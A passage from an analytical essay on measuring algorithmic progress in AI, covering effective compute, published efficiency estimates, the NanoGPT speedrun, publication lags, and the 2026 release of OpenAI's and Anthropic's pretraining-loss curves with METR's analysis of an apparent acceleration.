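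The current gap may be larger. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer thought these could be released safely. Some wanted to keep the best models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

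The sources were anonymous, and many were worried about safety, so they may have had a reason to emphasize how powerful the models were. Mills gives no benchmark scores and doesn't state the gap in months. But neither company's spokesperson disputed the description in the replies she quotes. OpenAI's pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said the company might hold models back even if that hurt the company. There is also strong evidence from mathematics, where an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years.

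If the labs keep their best models internal, outsiders would lose two of the channels described above, because they can't distill a model they can't use or draw inferences from its speed and price. They would also be slower to learn that a new approach works at all, and that knowledge is what prompted competitors to act after o1. Methods would still spread through gossip and job changes.

### Do ideas spread faster than know-how?

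The dated cases suggest that ideas spread within months. Competitors reproduced o1's kind of reasoning in about four months, academics came close to matching AlphaFold 2 in seven, and GPT-4's basic design leaked after three. A six-month embargo like DeepMind's would have lasted longer than OpenAI's head start on reasoning.

Others argue that the knowledge needed to train the very largest models doesn't spread this way. The GPT-4 leak was a list of sizes, from which a team can't learn how to keep an enormous run stable or which data to leave out. Epoch observes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs. If they could simply copy the leaders' results, they would not need so many experiments. Some innovations, including the Transformer, also bring larger gains as compute grows, so a small lab that copies one gains less from it.

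The evidence for this second view is harder to interpret, because the labs with the most know-how also have the most chips. Anthropic would probably stay ahead of a company with a tenth of its compute even if both knew the same things. The long gaps in cybersecurity and on private tests could come from either know-how or compute.

The evidence for fast diffusion is also biased, because outsiders can date a leak or a rediscovery only after it happens, so the average leaves out methods that are still secret. The typical lag for all the labs' methods must therefore be longer than the three to seven months in these cases, but outsiders can't calculate how much longer. Even for o1, more than two years after its release, OpenAI still hasn't published the recipe it used, though anyone can read one that produces a similar model.

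## Can algorithmic progress be measured from public work?

Researchers can estimate algorithmic progress from public work. For models published up to 2023, they estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. For the frontier labs' newer models, they usually have to guess the training compute before they can estimate progress. Recent estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from less than 2 times to about 60 times.

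### Effective compute

The usual unit is effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency factor

Physical compute is a model's training compute. The efficiency factor compares the lab's methods with those of an earlier date. Suppose a model took 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and a lab in 2023 can match it with 10²². The lab's efficiency factor is then 10 relative to 2020. If the lab uses the full 10²³, it has 10²⁴ operations of effective compute and gets a better model than anyone could have trained with that much physical compute in 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls growth in this factor "software progress" because some of the gain comes from better training data.

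Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out. They work out how much growth the extra labor and capital can explain and attribute the rest to technology. In AI, the efficiency factor accounts for whatever improvement the extra compute can't explain. This makes the method very sensitive to secrecy, because any error in the compute figure becomes an error in the factor. If an outsider thinks a model took five times as much compute as it did, its methods will look one-fifth as efficient as they are.

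### The 2024 baseline

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the standard estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three well-known sets of test text. Most of the results came from about 200 papers, and they tested 25 models themselves. For each model they needed the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. They could find all four for only about 231 models, from 2012 to 2023.

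Ho and colleagues started with the formula for loss from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. They replaced the parameter count N and the token count D with effective values that grow over time:

N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve. A program then searches for the values that best reproduce the recorded losses. If models from 2022 predict text better than models from 2016 with the same size and amount of data, a and b have to be positive. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every

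T = ln 2 / (a + b)

years. The best fit gave 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In yearly terms, methods became about 2.7 times as efficient, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Even so, Ho and colleagues found that growth in physical compute had contributed more to better models than better methods had.

Anson Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the one they chose predicted held-out models well. But it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho has since called clearly false in Epoch AI's article. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers' own technology can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61, compared with a factor of 7.5 for improvements shared by all developers. Researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that,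 because of the assumption of equal methods, the true growth rate could be as little as one-ninth of what Ho and colleagues estimated.

A recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate of algorithmic progress at about 3× per year but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study and still gives a range of 2× to 6× per year, which matches the narrower original interval. People who quote that range are probably too confident.

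### Gains that grow with scale

At 8 months per halving, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible, but the ones they found at first explained far less than the full gain.

Researchers took a small modern Transformer, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design common before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even after including other papers' estimates for changes they couldn't test, such as better data,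 the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

A second experiment found most of the missing gain. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and saw the gap between them widen. To reach an easy loss target, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. For a harder target it needed 29 times less. They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and estimated three gains:

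- 352 times from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer
- 3.7 times from dividing compute between parameters and text as Chinchilla did
- 2.6 times from everything else

These multiply to roughly 3,400 (the paper's own total is 3,360), or an improvement of about 2.1 times per year. The 22,000 figure is still 6.5 times larger. Better data, better tokenizers or many small inventions might account for the difference.

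If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from running two old ideas on more chips. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If a lab trained ever larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the design, their efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

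The argument relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the scale to which the conclusion applies. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap between the two designs. I put more weight on the finding that gains can grow with scale than on the figure of 352.

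If a method's benefit depends on the size of the training run, outsiders need to know a lab's compute to judge how good its methods are. Labs can judge their own methods more easily. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that they compare new methods with their own recent ones every few months, which would leave little room for differences in scale to distort the results. He wants labs to publish the data from these comparisons. Microsoft's efficiency-gain tests for MAI-Thinking-1 are a rare public example.

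### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a completely open record of algorithmic progress. Contestants race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2. The contest started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The contributors cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speedup. In June, an AI-driven effort lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026).

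Every record comes with its code, so readers can see what changed. METR used Claude Code to sort the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques imported from papers or software libraries gave a speedup of 6.7 times, adapted techniques 3.0 times and ideas invented during the contest 1.6 times. The best-known invention is Muon, an optimizer (the part of the program that decides how to adjust the parameters), which Moonshot AI later used to train Kimi K2. Another gain came after an AI agent discovered that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that human contestants had missed for months.

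Even with a record this complete, the yearly rate depends on the starting date. A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. But Karpathy's program reproduced a model from 2019, and many early contestants were adding techniques that had already been published. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. The *Origin* experiments imply 1.58-fold at a similar scale, a match he calls suspiciously close.

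Frontier labs can't simply copy the winning program. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has warned that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. Contestants can tune settings precisely for one model size, one dataset and eight chips, while a frontier lab has to keep a run stable across many thousands of chips. The rules fix the training data, so the contest can't measure gains from better data, and it doesn't include post-training. Gundlach also found no speedrun technique whose benefit clearly grows with scale, the kind that matters most to a large lab. Still, Muon did transfer to larger models, and the combined gains looked similar when contestants tried them on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

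### Newer estimates

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han used open models differently in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They picked one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Switching from the oldest dataset to the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Making both changes gave a gain of about 15 times over the six years, or 1.57 times a year.

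This is well below Ho's figure, and Patel and Han think that's partly because some methods help only in larger runs. They also warn that careful filtering probably helps small models more than large ones, which have the capacity for a lot of mediocre text. So their result doesn't show that data matters more than recipes at the frontier.

Other researchers use prices or benchmark scores instead of loss. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running open models at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year, after removing the effect of cheaper chips. This method needs no training-compute figures, but it measures the efficiency of running a model, which can improve at a different rate from the efficiency of training one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and compares scores with training compute. Epoch lists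 its main estimate of algorithmic progress as a factor of 6 each year, with a range of 2 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. For a given capability level, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them to measure how fast the required compute fell. An average over many levels, with subjective weights, gives 60 times a year, so the required compute halves about every two months. According to Epoch, the median estimate was 16 times a year, and the author, Aaron Scher, guessed 20 overall.

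Trend lines like these are often fitted to only a handful of models, which can give strange results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, but by Epoch's estimate it used a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

| Estimate | Basis | Efficiency gain per year |
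|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Open recipes and datasets, small models | 1.57× |
| Gundlach | NanoGPT speedrun, counted from 2019 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Losses of 231 models | About 3× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | About 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores and training compute | 6× |
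| MIRI | Least compute to reach a benchmark score | 60× |

In early 2026, Anson Ho's best guess was that training as a whole becomes 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, though he cautioned that the number could easily change. He also noted that at this rate, methods would have become a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though the two models' designs aren't very different. Better data, including text written by other models, could explain part of the gain.

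### How secrecy distorts the sample

Ho's method works only if developers disclose a model's size and how much text it was trained on. A researcher repeating the 2024 study today could include DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and MAI-Thinking-1, but would have to leave out the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google or guess their figures.

The sample therefore increasingly consists of open and smaller models, which would make progress look too slow if the closed labs' methods are improving faster. Suppose closed and open developers start out level, then closed methods become 5 times as efficient each year while open ones become 3 times as efficient. After three years the closed labs are 4.6 times as efficient as the open developers, but a study of open models still finds a threefold gain per year. Leaks and job changes would narrow this gap, but nobody outside the labs knows by how much.

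Distillation pushes the estimate the other way. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance for about 3% of the training compute, but it needed an already trained BERT to learn from. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute. An open model trained on a closed model's answers can therefore look very efficient even though another company paid for much of the work.

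Post-training is the largest omission. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, so leaving it out had little effect on the compute figures. Reasoning models changed this. Epoch estimates that the early ones improved performance on some benchmarks by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but there isn't enough public data on post-training compute to calculate a trend. Ho's sample ends in 2023, so it includes none of these models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses his 8.4-month estimate as one of its main inputs.

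Researchers can work around the missing compute figures by tracking capabilities alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures focus heavily on math and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Progress clearly sped up in some fields, but without the compute figures, these results can't show how much of the change came from better methods.

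### How much compute did GPT-5 take?

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) shows how much outsiders now have to guess. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Epoch concluded that GPT-5 broke this pattern and was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, which was released earlier the same year.

Epoch illustrates its argument with round numbers, assuming that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. If reasoning methods let a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4.5 by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch based its rough cost for GPT-4.5 partly on an estimate of about $500 million for Grok 4, another company's model. The tenfold saving is estimated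 from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

This explains how OpenAI could have used less compute, but not why it didn't use the compute it saved to train an even better model. Epoch thinks OpenAI was short of time, good post-training data and compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something. This is plausible but a guess about decisions inside the company. Epoch also thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

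The guess about compute greatly affects any estimate of algorithmic progress. Epoch notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its compute. If GPT-5 was one of them, an outsider who assumed the usual hundredfold increase would have overestimated its compute, and underestimated OpenAI's efficiency, by a factor of more than 30.

Anthropic has since confirmed that outsiders make this kind of mistake. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that people had generally overestimated the compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training, and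 a commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. An upper limit for unnamed models isn't enough to calculate an efficiency factor, but it suggests that efficiency estimates based on outsiders' compute figures for Claude were too low.

### What a publication lag hides

Even perfect papers would describe a lab's methods as they were some time ago. If efficiency doubles every T months and papers come out L months late, the lab's current methods are better than the published ones by a factor of

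2^(L/T)

If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, which is close to Ho's estimate, a lab that publishes six months late is 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, times as efficient as its papers show. If efficiency doubles every two months, as in MIRI's fastest estimate, the lab is 2^(6/2), or 8, times as efficient. It could then do with 10²⁵ operations what a reader of its papers would expect to take 8 × 10²⁵.

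The table applies the formula to DeepMind's six-month embargo and to two of the lags for reasoning models. A public recipe appeared four months after o1's release and fourteen months after the first report of Q*.

| Publication lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4× | 2× | 4× |
| 6 months | 1.7× | 2.8× | 8× |
| 14 months | 3.4× | 11× | 128× |

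A fixed publication lag hides more progress when progress is faster. Readers can correct for the delay if the rate is steady, but not if it changes. Suppose a lab's doubling time drops from eight months to two on January 1, and its papers always come out six months late. On July 1, the newest papers describe the methods of January, and none from the faster period have appeared yet. A reader who allows for six months of progress at the old rate would multiply by 1.7, but the correct factor is 8. By the end of December, the lab has made a 64-fold gain since the change, of which its papers show only the first eightfold.

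Nobody knows whether any lab's efficiency is doubling that fast. But Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. It is therefore no longer safe to correct for the lag using the old rate.

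## What did the figures released from inside the labs in 2026 show?

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Until then, outsiders had judged both companies' pretraining from leaks, prices and the models on sale. To many of them, OpenAI's pretraining seemed to have stalled from 2023 to 2025, and its figures matched that view. The figures also showed much faster improvement in 2026, which outsiders had some reason to expect but could not measure.

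### From probabilities to loss

To calculate pretraining loss, a lab looks up the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next in a text. It takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in the next:

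−ln(0.50) ≈ 0.69

−ln(0.25) ≈ 1.39

The loss over the two tokens is the average, 1.04. Running the calculation backward gives e^−1.04, or about 35%, which is the typical probability the model gave to the right token. (This is a geometric mean, so it comes out slightly below the ordinary average of 37.5%.)

OpenAI measured its models' losses on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. Because the code is private, outsiders can't repeat the measurement or score another company's model on it. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German article, lists the main values and the abilities that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, associates with them. The probabilities in the table are calculated from the losses.

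| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and math |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open math problems |
| Possible future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but he expects them to change the field |

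These differences look small for models so far apart in ability because even a weak model can predict much of any program, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a variable name. The improvement has to come from the few tokens that depend on understanding what the program does.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had worked out in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki doesn't claim to know what will appear between a loss of 0.68 and 0.70 either, and thinks nobody may be testing for it yet.

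### Why OpenAI published its figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but he published them because he thinks the industry urgently needs shared safety measures. He proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and that none cross a limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI models has improved by a specified amount. Benchmarks make poor limits because models soon score close to 100% on them, whereas OpenAI has used the same measure of loss for years.

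Pachocki's urgency comes from what happened in mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems began to appear one after another in a single internal chat thread, according to KIberblick. He thinks a similar burst of results could come in AI research as early as 2027.

A lab that wants common limits has a reason to publish evidence of fast progress. But the same chart also showed almost three years in which OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved, and a company choosing numbers to impress people would probably have left those years out.

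### How METR found a sevenfold acceleration

Two days later, Cotra and Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham published METR's analysis of the data. They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. If t is the number of years before or after that point and L₀ is the loss there, the lines are

L = L₀ − 0.022t before February 2026

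L = L₀ − 0.156t afterward

The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. A year at the old rate, a fall of 0.022, raises the typical probability of the right token by about 2%, which would take a model from GPT-4's 40% to 41%. A year at the new rate, a fall of 0.156, raises it by about 17%, which would take a model from 40% to 47%. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months at the new rate, compared with roughly three years at the old rate.

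METR notes that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. In these laws, loss approaches a floor. If a lab multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, the gap between its loss and the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so loss falls by less each time. For loss to fall by more each time, the lab has to increase compute faster than before, or improve its methods or data faster.

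The sevenfold figure is less certain than the acceleration itself. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026. But it fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The slow line therefore averages one quick improvement with a long period of almost none. Starting the line at GPT-4 would give a slope close to zero and a much larger ratio. The steep line covers only about nine months of releases, so its slope depends on a few models. METR gives a range of four to ten times depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

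Even the low end of that range would be a big change. On METR's fitted line, loss fell by roughly 0.12 in about nine months, 1.5 times the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR excluded from the fit one unreleased internal model that had an even lower loss.

### Could the measurement be misleading?

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The change would matter because loss is an average per token. Suppose the old tokenizer cut a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4 had an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer cut the same file into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model would still have a total loss of 910, but its loss per token would be 1.01.

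So an uncorrected change to longer tokens would make the newer model look worse than it was. It could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the flat stretch look flatter. It could not have caused a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

OpenAI also admits that the amount of test code is small, which makes each score less precise. The differences between models should be more reliable than the scores themselves, because all the models had to predict the same code, and an unusually easy or difficult file would affect all of them in the same direction.

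A harder problem, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, is that recent models train more heavily on code. A lab that doubled the share of code in its pretraining mix would probably see loss on code fall faster than loss on other text, even if the model had not improved overall. Patel and Han (2026) faced a related problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They had trained their models on different data, so they compared the models by their results on ten benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed dataset.

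Some evidence suggests that Ord's problem is small. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix. Models that did well on one of these generally did well on the others. But Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much code it uses or when that share changed. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though he accepts that it could be. A second curve for ordinary prose would do much to settle the question, and publishing it would take OpenAI very little effort.

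METR's use of release dates could also distort the slope. GPT-4 existed at least seven months before its release. If OpenAI had shortened this kind of delay by four months during 2026, nine months of releases would contain thirteen months of pretraining progress. The line would then look 1.4 times as steep as it should, which is far less than a factor of seven.

### Was the jump a backlog?

In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong accepted OpenAI's figures but argued that public information already explained most of the jump (gw, 2026). According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A new pretrained model, code-named Spud, followed around March 2026, very close to the date at which METR's two lines meet. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model as two years of research coming to fruition at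 the same time.

In this account, OpenAI's researchers still found better ways to choose data, adjust parameters and arrange the network during the stall, but the company couldn't combine them in a successful large run. It also kept gaining access to more chips. When the large runs worked, OpenAI could apply two years of improvements and a lot of unused computing capacity almost at once. The result would look like a sudden burst of progress even if the research had gone on at an ordinary pace.

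The later models fit too. gw guesses from OpenAI's chart and mathematical results that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months each, so OpenAI would have had time for a few successively larger runs, especially if some overlapped.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that a more dramatic one has to beat. The comment criticizes METR for leaving it out of the analysis and calls the main graph "clickbaity", since many people will look at the steep line and never read the details.

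OpenAI's chart gives some support to the idea. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later. So OpenAI could already reach that loss in early 2025 by training a larger model, and part of the apparent acceleration in 2026 was a return to it. This also means that the company's attempts to scale up didn't all fail, although GPT-4.5 did not lead to a series of better models.

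The jump also looks less strange against the long-run average. Loss fell from about 0.99 in late 2022 to just under 0.8 in late 2026, or about 0.05 a year. If OpenAI had improved steadily at that rate, nobody would have found a break in the trend. A program that stalls for three years and then catches up would improve much more slowly than the average at first and much faster later.

Still, the backlog explanation has some weak points. Brockman spoke of "two years of research" while promoting a new model, and executives often say such things on those occasions. Mowshowitz dates the improvement to GPT-5.3, and if OpenAI did not build GPT-5.3 on Spud, something else had already started the improvement. gw also wrote the explanation after seeing METR's graph, when it was easy to pick out the public facts that fit. Before November 22, the same facts would have been consistent with loss falling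 by half as much, or twice as much.

The backlog doesn't rule out that research also sped up. OpenAI fixed its pretraining, and by 2026 its researchers were working with much better AI models than two years earlier. If those models helped them find the problems, the jump would be due partly to the backlog and partly to AI speeding up AI research, but we can't tell from the loss figures how much each contributed.

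If the backlog explains most of the jump, OpenAI's loss should soon return to falling at something like 0.05 a year, because a backlog eventually runs out. If research has become permanently faster, the loss could keep falling at about 0.15 a year. Growth in computing capacity complicates this test, because OpenAI could keep up the fast rate for a while just by training larger models. So the backlog seems the better default explanation for the jump so far, but a poor reason to expect a slowdown in the next few months.

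### What could an attentive reader have known?

An outsider who followed OpenAI closely could have known by early 2026 that its pretraining had stalled and that it was trying to fix this. The public clues were:

- Epoch's estimate in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5
- reports in the technology press, including an article in The Information with the headline *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess*
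- online discussions in late 2025 about new OpenAI base models with the code names Shallotpeat and Garlic
- Brockman's description of Spud in 2026

These were estimates from other evidence, news stories, rumors and an executive's remark, not research papers about OpenAI's methods. Someone who read only OpenAI's papers and system cards would have missed both the stall and the recovery.

Readers could also have known to ask for loss and perplexity figures. OpenAI's researchers emphasized these measures over benchmarks when they talked publicly about pretraining GPT-4.5, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. OpenAI had not disclosed the results.

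The new figures support Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. According to Mowshowitz, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5. That is what one would expect if OpenAI had gone back to smaller training runs after GPT-4.5, but it isn't proof, because loss depends on methods and data as well as compute.

The European form for GPT-5.2 gave another clue, a sign of a new pretraining run, but it would have misled anyone who assumed that a new run meant a better base model. GPT-5.2's loss on OpenAI's code was close to that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

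OpenAI's methods may still have improved during the flat stretch. Erdil estimated from speed and price that GPT-4o had about an eighth as many parameters as GPT-4. If he was roughly right, OpenAI had learned to get a similar loss from a much smaller model, which is algorithmic progress that a chart of loss against time can't show. Raschka says he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That chart would be far more useful for separating the effect of better methods from that of more chips.

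Outsiders can't get around this by converting loss into effective compute, because they don't know the floor. Suppose the gap between loss and the floor shrinks in proportion to C^−0.1, where C is effective compute. The exponent is only an illustration, as is each of the two floors below. The growth in effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 is then

[(0.91 − floor) / (0.76 − floor)]¹⁰

This comes to about 17 with a floor of 0.3 and about 750 with a floor of 0.6. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go, and that near the floor a small improvement would correspond to a large jump.

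### Progress that loss misses

Pretraining loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses most of what made reasoning models better. In the clearest example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Pachocki lists this limitation among the weaknesses of his measure.

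Someone who had seen only the loss curve in 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI was hardly making progress, but customers could tell from the finished models alone that it was. For those years, the public evidence was more informative than the internal loss figure would have been.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress loss misses, using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Their sizes ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He corrected each base model's loss for differences between tokenizers, then fitted the formula

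ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

where ECI is the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The constant c shows how much scores rise each year among models with the same pretraining loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models with a fixed loss improved about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier.

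The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. Restricting the sample to one lab changed the result more than other variations did, but 52% stayed within the error bars. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to closed models, and it probably understates what happened at OpenAI in 2024. At 6.9 points a year, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken more than three years, but OpenAI made it in about one. His sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the gain from learning to build them.

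A low loss doesn't guarantee a better model either, as researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in a January 2026 preprint, according to KIberblick. The 2026 loss figures are still impressive, because OpenAI's models also made large gains in mathematics and security during the same months.

### Anthropic's curve

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own loss figures, and four days later it did. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's curve as a response in kind to OpenAI's. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is more doubtful about using it to limit development.

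According to Techkoll, his main objection is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased what models could do while barely changing their loss. A limit on loss would also encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and would give them time to find better training methods before the next limit. These objections are about policy, but they also affect how well the curves serve as evidence. If labs ever agree to limit loss, they will have a reason to make progress that loss doesn't reflect, and the published curve will become less informative.

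Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds this less clear than for OpenAI. This is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat in the years before, which makes any recovery look dramatic, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The difference fits the idea that OpenAI had an unusual backlog. But it is harder to attribute the whole acceleration to OpenAI's particular troubles, since Anthropic apparently sped up without the same stall.

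The two curves don't show which company is ahead, because the companies measured loss on different datasets. A loss of 0.8 on repetitive code could come from a worse model than a loss of 1.5 on varied prose. Comparing the slopes doesn't help, because the same improvement in a model can lower its loss by different amounts on different texts. The companies could make their losses comparable by testing their models on the same newly written text and correcting for the tokenizers. Ivanov did something similar for the open models, using only data from after their training ended.

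Outsiders would also need the compute for each point on the curve to work out how much Anthropic's methods and data had improved. On the same day, Anthropic disclosed only an upper limit on compute for most of its 2026 models.

### Why didn't capability scores accelerate too?

METR found no break in early 2026 in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own equivalent, the MCI. One would expect a break if OpenAI's base models began to improve seven times faster at that time, because its finished models should then improve faster too. METR's researchers suggested an explanation in a December 5 note, which Techkoll describes.

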